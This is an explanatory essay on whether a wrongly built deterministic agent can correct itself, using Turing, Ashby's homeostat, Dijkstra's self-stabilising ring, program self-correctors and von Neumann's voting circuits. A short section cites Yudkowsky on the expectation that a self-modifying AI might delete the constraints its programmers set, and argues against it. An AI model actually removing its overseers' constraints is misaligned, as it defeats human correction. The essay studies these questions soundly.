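# Can a wrongly built deterministic agent repair itself? The argument from fixed design

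## What the argument says

The argument from fixed design concerns machines and other agents whose behaviour follows strictly from their make-up. Suppose the builders of such an agent made a mistake in its program or its goal. Everything the agent then does follows from the mistaken construction, including anything it does about the mistake. The conclusion is that the agent cannot correct itself, so repair has to come from outside. "Fixed design" is a descriptive label, not an established name. People who have argued along these lines in computing, cybernetics and the study of AI risk use other terms, and some of them do not go nearly as far as saying that self-correction is impossible.

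### Terms

A deterministic system is one whose present state and input together fix its next state. In symbols:

next state = F(state, input)

Here F is a rule that gives exactly one next state for each combination of state and input. Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave the example of a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever, worked from outside, holds it still. The state is which of its three positions the wheel is in, and the input is the position of the lever. F takes position 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 when the lever is off, and leaves the position unchanged when the lever is on. Anyone who knows where the wheel starts and what the lever does can work out every later state.

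A system's construction is the part that fixes how it responds, which may be its rule, its program, its weights (the numbers a neural network acquires in training) or its goal. A standard is whatever is used to judge a state, a method or a goal right or wrong. Turing's wheel has a construction but no standard of its own. If the owner wanted the lamp to light in position 2 and the maker wired it to position 3, the wheel is wrong by the owner's standard, and it will keep turning as before.

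Defects come in three kinds, and the navigation unit in a delivery van could have any of them.

- **Defect of state:** a wrong value in memory, while the rule that acts on it is sound. The unit still has the driver's old address under "home", and it guides him faultlessly to a house he has left.
- **Defect of method:** a faulty or inefficient way of computing or pursuing something, judged by a goal the system already has. The unit looks for the quickest route but assumes that traffic always moves at the speed limit, so it often picks a slow one.
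- **Defect of objective:** a goal that differs from the one the designers intended. The designers wanted quick routes that keep vans away from a school, and what they wrote down was "least time".

The difference between method and objective matters a good deal for repair. A unit that assumes clear roads is already built to find the quickest route, so it could time its own journeys and find that its estimates are too short. But no number of timed journeys would give it evidence against the street past the school, because that street really is the quickest route.

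### The premises and the two conclusions

Set out in steps, with the agent's starting state counted as part of its construction, the argument begins like this:

1. Whatever a deterministic agent does follows from its construction and its input.
2. The agent's construction is wrong by some standard.
3. Repairing that construction would itself be something the agent does.

From these premises a conditional conclusion follows: the agent repairs itself only if its construction and its input already lead to the repair.

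If the agent repairs itself, the repair is part of its behaviour. Its behaviour follows from its construction and input, so these led to the repair. The proof does not use the second premise, so it would equally show that a perfectly sound machine makes tea only if its construction and input lead it to do so. The conditional conclusion is therefore safe but rather uninformative, since it leaves open whether any particular agent will repair itself.

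The stronger conclusion is that no internal route exists, an internal route being a course of events, produced by the system's own construction, that ends with the defect removed. To get there one needs a further premise:

4. A wrong construction contains nothing that leads to its own repair.

The first three premises don't imply this one, as an imaginary shop till shows. One instruction in the till's program subtracts every discount twice. The programmer has also included a nightly check that runs three sample sales and compares the results with three worked answers. If they disagree, the check replaces the discount instruction with a second version. The till is deterministic, but it corrects its own construction overnight without anyone touching it.

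A defender can reply that only part of the construction was wrong, and that the construction as a whole, including the nightly check, never was. But that reply makes "a wrong construction" mean one that does not lead to its own repair. The fourth premise is then true by definition, and nobody can apply it to a machine without first finding out whether the machine can repair itself, which is what the argument was supposed to settle. If "wrong" keeps its ordinary sense, the premise is a factual claim that is false of the till but may well be true of many other machines. It has to be tested case by case, and the results may differ for different kinds of defect.

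For each case, we can ask what was wrong, what repaired it, where the standard of correctness came from, and what would have happened if that standard had been wrong too. These questions are easy to answer for the till. The discount instruction was wrong, and the nightly check repaired it. The standard came from the programmer, who worked out the three answers. If the standard had been wrong too, the check would have found a mismatch in a sound till and replaced a good instruction with a bad one.

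The first premise is about the complete rule F, which is fixed, but the defect may lie in the program, which can change. A digital computer stores its program in the same place as the numbers it works on, so running the machine can alter the program. Turing asked how a machine's rules of operation can change if they describe completely how it will react whatever its history. He answered that the complete rules never change, and that learning alters more modest rules, which hold only for a time. He offered the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby later gave a formal version of the point that the complete rule stays fixed.

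A construction can "already lead to the repair" even if the builders neither foresaw the repair nor wrote it out. Turing considered it a fallacy, common among philosophers and mathematicians, to assume that all the consequences of a fact come to mind along with the fact. His machines often surprised him. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that returned one sixteen-figure number when given another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next. A repair could likewise be determined by the construction from the start without anyone knowing what it is.

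### A program that prints before it computes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, stated the conditional conclusion in *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008). He was answering people who expect an AI that can modify its own source code to delete the constraints its programmers gave it. He replied that the program is the AI, and that there is no ghost inside the computer that reads the program and decides whether to follow it. Any decision to delete the constraints would have to come from the original source code. However obvious a step may seem to a human, the machine takes it only if a chain of causes leads there from the programmers' instructions and whatever dependence on sensory data they built in. The machine will therefore neither revolt against its design nor reform it unless that chain leads it to do so.

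The argument does not rule out good results that nobody specified. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, a chess computer that used its makers' code to find better moves than they could have written down.

His best illustration is an anecdote from a website of programmers' stories. A beginner asked his tutor why his program always gave zeroes. The program read in the number and price of apples and of carrots, then printed the total for each and the grand total before calculating them. The tutor pointed out that a program cannot print correct results before it has computed them. Surprised, the student replied that the right solution was logical and that the computer should put the instructions in the right order.

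The program in fact has a second fault of the same type, which the tutor's answer passes over. Among the three calculations, the grand total comes first, ahead of the two subtotals that it adds up. Take 3 apples at 2 each and 4 carrots at 1 each, and let every variable start at zero:

| Order of the steps | Apples | Carrots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the student wrote them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Printing moved to the end, nothing else changed | 6 | 4 | 0 |
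| Each value computed before any step that uses it | 6 | 4 | 10 |

A computer that runs the lines from top to bottom will always give the first row, whatever the quantities and prices. Nothing in its construction compares the output with anything or can move a line, so the fourth premise is true of this machine.

One of the first commenters on the post sided with the student and wrote that he should use a functional language, in which each line states what a value is and leaves open when to compute it. A computer could easily handle the lines in any order, as long as input and output stay in sequence and each variable receives only one value. When the run reaches the line that prints the grand total, the system looks up the total's definition, which depends on the two subtotals, which in turn depend on the quantities and prices. It then works back up from these to the total. The student's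 ten or so lines give the third row of the table without being reordered.

The designers of the second language supplied the repair years before, when they built in the rule that a value must exist before anything uses it. Neither the student nor his text, which is the same in both cases, supplied it. The construction consists of the text and the language together, and with the second language it contains a route that it lacked with the first. So the commenter is right about what computers can do, but Yudkowsky's claim still stands, because the reordering also comes at the end of a chain that somebody started.

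The standard in that language is narrow. If the student had typed a plus sign instead of a multiplication sign, the system would still have ordered the steps correctly and printed 5 for the apples. The rule can also be wrong for the job. A bank's program might print a customer's balance and then add the day's interest under the same variable name, and the printing has to come first if the customer is to see the old balance. The commenter needed the condition that each variable receives only one value because, without it, the dependencies no longer determine what the programmer meant.

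Much later, a commenter on the same post observed that since the release of Copilot, an assistant that writes code from plain-English requests, the student's way of talking to computers suddenly appears to work, at least for small jobs. That is fair, and coding assistants have since gone far beyond small jobs. But their ability to guess what a beginner meant also came from their makers, who trained them on large amounts of code and text that people had written.

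Yudkowsky himself did not hold the stronger conclusion. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), he denied that a machine has a core of reasonableness that would override its own mistaken source code once it met the right argument. But he added in a parenthesis that programmers could deliberately design an AI to review its own code and possibly hand it back to them. The mind doing the reviewing would still be the one they had made.

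### Why a die does not help

The argument also applies to an agent that makes some of its choices at random. Turing considered a computer with a random element, whose instructions include throwing a die and storing the result. He remarked that an observer cannot normally tell such a machine from a deterministic one that makes its choices by the digits of π. Each throw can be treated as another input, so that next state = F(state, input, throw). The conclusion is then almost the same as before, that the agent repairs itself only if its construction, its input and its throws lead to the repair.

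A machine that rewrites its program at random may hit on the right program, so chance does provide a possible route to repair. But random changes will do damage far more often, and the machine will lose the right program as easily as it found it unless something keeps the good changes and discards the bad. Another of Turing's examples illustrates this. To find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, one can count upwards from 51 or pick numbers at random. Counting reaches the answer, 81, on the thirty-first try, while picking at random takes about 150 tries on average. Both searches stop at 81 because the searcher tests each number. Without that test, a random search would pick 81 and then continue to other numbers.

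Turing expected the random method to beat the systematic one where there are many solutions, and he recommended a random element for learning machines. He also described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "or some other criterion". Randomness changes which candidates the search tries and how soon, but the criterion still has to come from the construction or from the input. The fourth premise is therefore still the one to test.

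### Wrong by whose standard

Turing distinguished two ways for a machine to go wrong. In an error of functioning, a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion can arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the output. A machine that types "0 = 1" all day may be working perfectly. The student's computer was also working perfectly, but its zeroes were false because they appeared next to the word "Total", which a reader took to mean the cost of the shopping.

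"The construction is wrong" therefore always means "wrong by some standard", and the second premise does not require the agent to hold that standard. If the agent does not hold it, more evidence and better arguments may achieve nothing. Yudkowsky gives an example in which two reasoners draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One puts the chance of red on the next draw at 5/7 and the other at 2/7. Both have correctly applied Bayes's rule, the usual rule for revising probabilities, but they started from different priors, the probabilities they held before the first draw. The second reasoner has made no mistake by its own standard, even though it looks foolish by the first one's.

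In *Created Already In Motion* (2008), Yudkowsky made the same point about action, using the invented word "fuzzle" for what a mind ought to do. A mind can believe that pulling a toddler off the railway tracks is fuzzle. It can even be given a proof that minds which act on such beliefs are more fuzzle than minds which do not. It still won't act unless it already has a process that turns the label into action, or one that replaces its source code with code it believes to be more fuzzle. A rock has neither process, so arguing with it has no effect. A commenter objected that having to start somewhere does not mean starting in the right place. The objection is sound, and it also applies to the mind that replaces its own code. That mind changes itself according to its belief about what is better, so if the belief is mistaken, it will carry the mistake into its new code.

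A pseudonymous 2015 post about machine learning, *Are there really no ghosts in the machine?*, objected to Yudkowsky that programmers no longer write an AI line by line. They write a seed program, which learns from its situation and alters itself without human intervention. One commenter replied that a learning program still executes exactly its code, and that when it fails to do what it is "supposed to", the expectation it fails to meet is the programmer's. Another asked how anyone would use learning to find the right goal. A learner needs some way to sort examples into good and bad, and anyone who could build a sorter that gets this right would already have solved the problem of the goal. Whether a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right sorting for itself is disputed, but even if it did, it would still need some reason, in its construction or its input, to act on the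 answer.

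## Ashby's machine that cannot change its own rule

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In a 1947 paper he argued that a strictly determinate machine can change its own organisation, and in a 1962 paper he argued that no machine can. The two claims are compatible because the first applies to a part of a machine and the second to the whole machine.

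### A machine with a switch in it

Ashby (1947), in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, saw much evidence that the nervous system is a strictly determinate physical and chemical system, and also that it reorganises itself and so changes behaviour. Some people thought it could not be both determinate and self-reorganising. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, later gave an example of such a reorganisation. A student looks down a compound microscope, sees the object off to the right, and has to push the slide still farther to the right to centre it. No one is born with nerve connections for this reversed relation, and beginners are clumsy at it, but after a few days they do it properly.

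The 1947 paper reconciles the two facts with variables that change in steps. Such a variable holds one value and then jumps to another, like an electric switch. While the switch stays put, an observer can describe the rest of the machine by a rule that leaves the switch out. Once it flips, the rest of the machine follows a different rule. An old washing machine with a clockwork dial is an example. The drum turns slowly when the dial is at "wash" and fast when it is at "spin", and the machine itself moves the dial. An observer who left out the dial would say that the drum had changed its own rule.

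The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, credits this paper with the first sustained use of "self-organizing" in print. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* repeats a claim that the term first appeared in a 1954 paper by Farley and Clark, but this paper used it seven years earlier.

### The proof

In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) returned to the term "self-organizing" and separated two meanings. In the first, which he accepted, separate parts become joined. Graham Berrisford's *More on self-organisation varieties* (2017), which quotes Ashby's paper, gives a growing crystal as an example. In the second, a machine changes from a bad way of behaving to a good one. Ashby wrote of this meaning, "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense." A self-repairing machine would have to make this second kind of change, so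 his proof bears directly on the argument from fixed design.

The argument depends on what "organisation" means. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Machine* preserves a definition from one of Ashby's 1961 handouts, in which a machine is a set of states closed under a mapping, so each state leads to exactly one next state, which also belongs to the set. The organisation is the mapping, f. Now suppose that a machine changes its own f. The proof, which Shalizi outlines, goes as follows.

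1. If f changes, it must depend on something, and the obvious candidate is the machine's own state. There is then a whole family of rules, with the rule f_s in force whenever the machine is in state s.
2. In state s the next state is therefore f_s(s). Write F(s) for this. F gives exactly one next state for each state, so it is a mapping like any other, and it never changes. The machine had the organisation F all along, and the family of rules was a roundabout way of describing it.
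3. Let f depend instead on something outside the machine, x. Now the organisation really can change, but x changed it, so the machine has not reorganised itself.
4. Count x as part of the machine. A state is now a pair (s, x). If the enlarged machine is determinate, a single mapping takes each pair to the next, and that mapping never changes either.

The second step holds because the machine can't use most of the entries in its family of rules. With four states, there are four rules of four entries each, but the machine can use only four of the sixteen entries, because each rule is in force in only one state. People tend to resist this step because a family of rules sounds richer than a single rule.

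Letting the rule change with time does not help either. A machine that follows one rule before midnight and another afterwards needs some kind of clock to register that midnight has come. The clock is either outside the machine, as x was in step 3, or inside it, where its reading is part of the state. The same applies to a rule that depends on the machine's history, since the machine can respond to its past only through some trace that the past has left.

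### Four states

The smallest useful example has two parts. P is a lamp, with 0 for off and 1 for on. R is a register that also holds 0 or 1, and it selects the lamp's rule. While R is 0, the lamp comes on and stays on. While R is 1, the lamp goes off and stays off. R changes from 0 to 1 once the lamp is on, and after that it never changes back. Together these facts give one table:

| Present state (P, R) | Next state (P, R) |
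|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Suppose the owner wants the lamp off, but the maker has mistakenly shipped the machine with R at 0. With R and the lamp both at 0, the lamp comes on. Then R changes to 1, the lamp goes off, and nothing further changes. Someone who watches only the lamp sees 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. The lamp stays on after the first 1 but goes off after the second, so this observer will rightly conclude that the lamp's rule has changed. Someone who has the table can see that all four lines are the same as before.

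The bad rule for the lamp is still there, in the two lines where R is 0. The machine has left those lines and can't return to them on its own, because no line with R at 1 leads to a state with R at 0. I think self-repair in any determinate machine works this way. The complete rule always keeps its bad entries, and the machine moves to states where they no longer apply. If someone accidentally resets R to 0, the lamp will again come on for two steps and then go off.

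### How much the proof excludes

Shalizi does not dispute the steps of Ashby's argument, but he objects that most people mean something else by "self-organisation". He is surely right about usage. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) reports his own definition, a rise in statistical complexity, which is roughly the least information about a system's present state needed to predict it as well as possible. Statistical complexity can rise under a rule that never changes, so a machine can be self-organising in his sense but not in Ashby's. However, Shalizi's definition doesn't show that a wrongly built machine can repair itself, because it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, and a system can grow more complex while moving toward a wrong answer.

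The proof's conclusion uses the words "bad" and "good", but none of its four steps depends on them, which is a simpler reason to doubt that the proof counts against self-repair. The same steps would prove that no machine can change from a good way of behaving to a bad one, so anyone who reads the theorem as showing that machines cannot repair themselves must also accept that they cannot wear out. For example, the thickness of a car's brake pads is part of the car's state, so the complete mapping covers worn pads as well as new ones. In the strict sense, the car's organisation is still the same on the day the pads wear thin and the brakes fail.

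The argument still allows one part of a fixed whole to repair another. Ashby himself wrote that the appearance of self-organisation arises when a machine S is coupled to a second machine, and that S can then be self-organising within the combined system. The lamp is self-organising in this sense within the system of lamp and register.

Berrisford draws a stronger conclusion. He says that reorganising a system requires a separate, higher system, which takes in the present version of the lower one, turns it into a new version and puts that into operation. To go from bad to good, he adds, the higher system must also have some way of telling better from worse. This last point is correct and important, but the hierarchy doesn't follow from the proof, which requires only that whatever changes P's rule does not lie in P alone. In the lamp machine, neither part is above the other. The register R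 selects the lamp's rule, and the lamp selects R's rule: R keeps its value while the lamp is off and becomes 1 while the lamp is on.

One of Berrisford's readers suggested that a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of instructions, might be a real exception. Berrisford left the matter open. A Turing machine is not an exception, because Turing's point about complete rules applies here too. The machine can rewrite a program stored on its tape, but its table of instructions does not change. The tape is part of the machine's state and corresponds to the register.

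The theorem forces us to decide where the machine ends. Heinz von Foerster, another cyberneticist, argued that only organisms and their environments taken together organise themselves, according to Principia Cybernetica Web. A boundary that wide includes a mechanic with a spanner and makes every repair internal, while a narrow enough boundary makes every repair external, since it leaves the register outside the lamp. So we have to say what belongs to the agent before asking whether it can correct itself from within, and then keep to that boundary even if the answer is awkward. It is sensible to draw it around whatever the builders delivered.

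### The homeostat

Ashby finished building the homeostat in 1948, although Jeffrey Goldstein describes it as a hypothetical machine in his introduction to a reprint of the 1962 paper. It had four units, each with a magnet that could swing to either side of a central position. Each unit sent out a current that depended on how far its magnet had swung, and the currents from all four units acted on each magnet. With the wrong connections, a small disturbance would grow until the magnets swung as far as they could go.

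The positions of the magnets were the machine's essential variables, the quantities that must stay within limits for the system to keep working. In an animal, body temperature is one. Each unit also had a stepping switch with 25 positions, and each position changed how the unit responded to an incoming current. The switch did nothing while the magnet stayed near the centre. When the magnet went past its limit, the switch moved to another position and kept moving at intervals until the magnet came back. The four switches together had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

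Goldstein says that the upper level of the machine reset the lower level's connections at random. The resets were random in the sense that nobody had matched the settings to any particular disturbance. But the values, which came from a table of random numbers, were fixed once they were on the switches, so the machine was still determinate.

In a typical trial, the experimenter disturbed the machine and waited to see whether it would settle. *Counting with Cilia*, a paper on computation in simple organisms, describes the harshest disturbance, a reversal of polarity that made a current push a variable in the opposite direction. The homeostat could recover even from this by changing its internal organisation.

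An imaginary unit shows how. Its needle is at a distance d from the centre, and every second d changes by c × d, where c is the present setting of the switch. Stops on either side keep the needle from going past 20, and whenever d is greater than 10, the switch moves to its next setting. The first three settings are −0.5, −3 and +0.5. With the first setting, a needle at 8 moves to 4, then 2, then 1, approaching the centre as it should. Then, with the needle at 2, the experimenter reverses a wire, so that every setting takes effect with the opposite sign.

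| Setting | Effect with the wire reversed | Needle, second by second |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | grows by half | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75, 10.1 |
| −3 | quadruples, up to the stop | 20 |
| +0.5 | halves | 10, 5, 2.5 and so on |

Neither the first setting nor the third is right or wrong in itself, because the first works only before the reversal and the third only after it. Ashby's example is an engine-driver who crosses to the other side of his cab. Bending his elbow used to close the throttle but now opens it, so the movement that was the correct response to a red light is now dangerous.

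The homeostat therefore repairs a defect of method. When circumstances make its way of keeping its magnets near the centre a bad one, the switches replace it. Its builder supplied both the test, which is the limits, and every possible repair, since the machine can find only the settings on its switches. In Goldstein's account, a homeostat "expired" if its new setting failed to work.

The method is also slow when there are many parts. Suppose a machine has twenty switches, each with an even chance of being in a good position on any try. If all twenty have to be good at once, the machine will need about a million tries on average. If each switch can find a good position separately and then stay there, it will need about forty. Ashby knew of this difficulty and spent three chapters on the shortcomings of his principle in systems without part-functions, his term for variables that stay constant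 some of the time. He thought a brain needed many part-functions, as well as variables that change in steps.

### If the limits are wrong

All this assumes the limits are in the right place. Suppose the builder of the imaginary unit had set the limit at 25, beyond the stops. After the reversal the needle would go to 20 and stay there, and the switch would never move. If he had set the limit at 1, the unit would have damaged itself before anyone reversed anything. Suppose a knock sent the needle to 4. The setting of −0.5 would have brought it back within seconds, but 4 is over the limit, so the switch would move on to −3 and the needle would swing to −8.

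Limits in the wrong place can be worse than limits that are too wide or too narrow, which at least produce a machine that visibly doesn't work. Suppose the permitted range runs from 5 to 15 on one side of the centre, and one of the settings is 0, which leaves the needle wherever it is. The unit will reject every setting that brings the needle to rest at the centre, but if it reaches the 0 setting with the needle at 10, it will keep that setting and pass its own test. The defect is in the objective, and the switches can't correct it, because they move only when the needle is outside the range and nothing in the machine checks the range itself. A builder could add a third part that resets the limits, but that part would need its own test.

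In a passage of the 1962 paper quoted by Principia Cybernetica Web, Ashby wrote that every determinate system goes to equilibrium, and that in doing so it leaves most of its states and keeps a few, so every machine selects. This might suggest that a machine can do without a test from its builder. Shalizi calls a similar statement in the summary of *Design for a Brain* an overstatement, because some chaotic systems wander over nearly all their possible states and never settle. Turing's wheel, with the lever off, is a simpler counterexample, since it goes round its three positions for ever and leaves none of them out. A machine that does settle may also settle in a bad state, since even a needle jammed against its stop is in equilibrium.

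Ashby's partial answer for living things was natural selection, which over many generations removes animals whose inborn responses don't suit their surroundings. He thought that unstable patterns of behaviour in a nervous system similarly tend to destroy themselves and leave the stable ones. Selection explains how animals come to have limits that mostly keep them alive without anyone having chosen those limits. It doesn't let an individual animal correct wrong limits, because it works by killing the animal or leaving it without offspring.

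## Programs that correct their own errors

A homeostat is not guaranteed to have a switch setting that works. Computer scientists have since designed systems that provably repair damage within certain limits. Some correct wrong values in memory, and others get right answers from a program that contains mistakes.

### A ring that recovers from any state

In *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (1974), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra studied small machines that have to take turns, as computers do when they share a printer. Each machine can read only its own memory and its neighbours', so none can detect whether the whole system is in a correct state. In the designs Dijkstra knew of, a system that got into a wrong state could stay there for ever, and usually did. He called a system self-stabilising if it reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of moves,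 whatever state it starts in. As far as he knew, it had been an open question for more than a year whether any non-trivial system could do this.

One of his solutions puts the machines in a ring and numbers them from 0 to N. Each machine holds a whole number from 0 to K − 1, where K is greater than N. A machine may move only when it has what Dijkstra called a privilege, and the rules are short:

- Machine 0 has a privilege when its number equals that of its left neighbour, machine N. Its move is to add 1 to its number, going back to 0 after K − 1.
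- Any other machine has a privilege when its number differs from its left neighbour's. Its move is to copy the neighbour's number.

The ring is in a legitimate state when exactly one machine has a privilege. If several have one, a "daemon" picks which of them moves, and the ring has to return to a legitimate state no matter which machines the daemon picks. The daemon's choices count as input, so the ring is deterministic in the sense used here.

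Suppose there are four machines, K is 4, and a power surge has left the numbers 2, 0, 3 and 2 in memory. All four machines then have a privilege.

| Numbers in machines 0 to 3 | Machines with a privilege | Machine that moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| 3, 0, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 3, 0, 0, 2 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 3, 3, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |
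| 0, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 1 |

The ring is in order after three moves, and from then on a single privilege travels round it.

Dijkstra left the proof to his readers, but it is short. There is always at least one privilege, because if machines 1 to 3 have none, all four numbers are equal and machine 0 has a privilege. While machine 0 stands still, the others eventually run out of numbers to copy, so machine 0 always gets to move again. At the start, machines 1 to 3 hold at most three different numbers, so they lack at least one of the four possible numbers, in this case 1. Machine 0 counts upwards and eventually reaches 1, and no other machine can hold a 1 before then, since they only copy. Machine 0 must then wait until machine 3 also holds a 1, which has to get there through machines 1 and 2. By that time all four numbers are 1, and only machine 0 has a privilege. The ring then stays in order,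 because each move ends the mover's privilege and can create a new one only in the machine to its right.

Nothing in the ring detects the fault. The homeostat had limits that set off its switches, but no machine in the ring counts privileges or compares the present state with a legitimate one. The standard of one privilege at a time was in Dijkstra's specification. He chose rules that bring the ring to that standard from any state, so he did not have to foresee power surges or anything else that might corrupt the numbers.

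The guarantee covers errors in the numbers, but only if the rules are intact. If the surge had also overwritten machine 0's rule with the copying rule that the others follow, every machine could end up with the same number. No machine would then differ from its neighbour, so none would ever move again. Dijkstra wrote that the crucial discovery was that the machines could not all be identical.

The standard may also be wrong for the job. An office with two printers might need two machines at work at once, but if someone starts the ring with two privileges, it removes one, just as it removes extra ones caused by a power surge. C. S. Scholten generalised the design so that the number of privileges settles at any constant, but the designer has to choose the constant beforehand.

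### Outvoting a faulty program

Around 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a way to get right answers from a program that is partly wrong. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes their method. It has two parts, a tester that estimates how often a program P goes wrong and a corrector that works out the answer for one input from P's answers for others. Checking P against a second program would be risky, since a programmer who made a mistake in the first is likely to repeat it in the second. The tester therefore has to run faster than any correct program for the same function, which ensures that it doesn't just compute the function again.

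Suppose that P should compute 3x mod 7, the remainder when 3x is divided by 7, but returns 0 for x = 5:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| P(x) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

The corrector can find the answer for 5 by subtracting P(r) from P(5 + r), because 3(5 + r) − 3r equals 3 × 5 for every r. This works whenever r avoids the bad entry, as most choices do. Sums and differences wrap round at 7, so 5 + 2 counts as 0.

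| r | P(5 + r) − P(r) | Result mod 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 − 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 − 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 − 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 − 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 − 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 − 4 | 1 |

Five of the seven results are 1, which is the right answer. The other two are wrong because they use P(5). The same vote also gives the right answer for every other x, so a maintenance routine could take all seven votes and write the winners into P's table. P would then be sound without outside intervention, and an entirely deterministic process would have repaired a defect of method.

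Real programs have too many inputs for the corrector to try every r, so it draws some at random. If P is wrong for at most one input in eight, each draw has at least a three-quarters chance of using two correct entries. According to Warmbrand, 12 ln(1/β) draws then reduce the chance of a wrong final answer to β. For a chance of one in a thousand, that is 83 draws.

However, this works only if P makes few errors. If P were also wrong for x = 1, only three of the seven results above would be 1, short of a majority. Each result uses two entries, so the right answer is guaranteed a majority only if fewer than a quarter of the entries are wrong. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (2026) includes a similar theorem for polynomials, in which the faulty function may differ from the right one on up to a quarter of inputs.

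In *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, Blum and Wasserman (1996) proposed building checkers and correctors into hardware and software. They were concerned with arithmetic errors like those of Intel's Pentium chip, which got a small share of its divisions wrong.

### A wrong program that agrees with itself

The corrector relies on P being mostly right, and the tester checks whether it is. One test picks two inputs, x and y, and compares P(x) + P(y) with P(x + y), which must be equal for any program that multiplies by a fixed number. The faulty P above fails this test for 16 of the 49 possible pairs.

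If P computes 4x mod 7 everywhere, it is wrong for six of the seven inputs but passes the test for all 49 pairs. In the vote on x = 5, all seven results are 6, the remainder when 4 × 5 is divided by 7. The margin is therefore larger than it was for the program with only one mistake. If someone corrected the table entry for x = 5 to 1 by hand, five of the seven results would still be 6, and the maintenance routine would restore the wrong answer.

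*A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) gives a general result of this type for programs that map strings of bits to a single bit. If such a program fails the addition test for only a small share ε of pairs, then for every input one answer gets at least about 1 − 4ε of the votes. The result does not involve the function the program was meant to compute, so agreement among P's answers ensures that the corrector has a definite answer, but that answer may be wrong.

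Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's tester would reject this program because of a second check, which here is whether P(x + 1) equals P(x) + 3. The program multiplies by 4, so it fails this check every time. But someone who knew what P was supposed to compute had to supply the 3.

That person needs to know only one number, the correct multiplier. There are 7⁷ = 823,543 possible tables for P, and only seven of them pass the addition test for every pair, one for each multiplier from 0 to 6. P can't supply the correct multiplier itself. *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers* (Devadas and Rubinfeld, 2014) gives one algorithm that tests whether a program multiplies by a particular number b, and another that tests whether it multiplies by any fixed number at all. The first needs b in advance. The second works out b from the program's own output, so it would find nothing wrong with a program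 that multiplies by 4, even if the program should multiply by another number.

Once their first algorithm has b, it needs only about 800 rounds of testing, however many inputs there are, to have at least a three-quarters chance of exposing a program that is wrong for at least an eighth of them. But if the owner types 4 instead of 3 for b, the algorithm will pass the wrong program and very likely fail the right one.

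### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

So far we have assumed that the voting itself works perfectly. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956. He considered machines in which every part, including those that take the vote, sometimes fails at random.

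His basic part is the majority organ, which has three input lines and one output line and passes on whatever value at least two of the inputs carry. It malfunctions with probability ε. Suppose that three copies of a machine feed it, that all three should give the same result, and that each is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. At least two of them are then wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the organ works, or if the majority is right and the organ fails, which gives

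new error = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Repeating the process, with three copies of the new arrangement feeding another organ, gives the figures below.

| Round | ε = 1%, copies start 20% wrong | ε = 20%, copies start 20% wrong | ε = 1%, copies start 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 26.2% | 88.8% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 30.2% | 95.6% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 33.1% | 98.4% |
| In the long run | 1.0% | 50% | 99.0% |

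If each organ's error rate ε is below 1/6, voting reduces the output's error almost to the level of a single organ's. Above 1/6, voting makes even a fairly good result worse, and the error climbs to 50%, where the output is unrelated to the input.

A whole machine needs more reliable parts than that, because organs that compute alternate with organs that restore a clean signal, and both kinds add errors. Von Neumann's first construction works only if ε is below 0.73%. He said that this figure had no absolute significance and that further tripling could relax it, but that the limit of 1/6 was essential. The construction also needs a very large number of organs, because each further layer of the original machine triples the number. A machine ten layers deep would need about 59,000. He called this impractical and went on to a design that carries each signal on a bundle of lines.

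Formulas, which are circuits where each part feeds only one other, also have a limit. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) reports Pippenger's proof that they cannot compute every function if their parts fail too often. For parts with three inputs, the bound is a failure rate of one in three.

The last column of the table corresponds to the program that multiplies by 4. If the copies are wrong more often than right, the majority vote is almost always wrong. This can easily happen when all the copies come from the same faulty blueprint, because their mistakes are then no longer independent. If three machines run without malfunction but are all built to multiply by 4, they give the same wrong answer, and voting can't correct it.

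### What has to stay sound

In all these repairs, the complete rule leads from the defective state to one that meets the standard, as the conditional conclusion requires. Dijkstra, Blum and von Neumann could show this without knowing which fault would occur, because they knew in advance what the fault would leave intact and had already defined what would count as correct.

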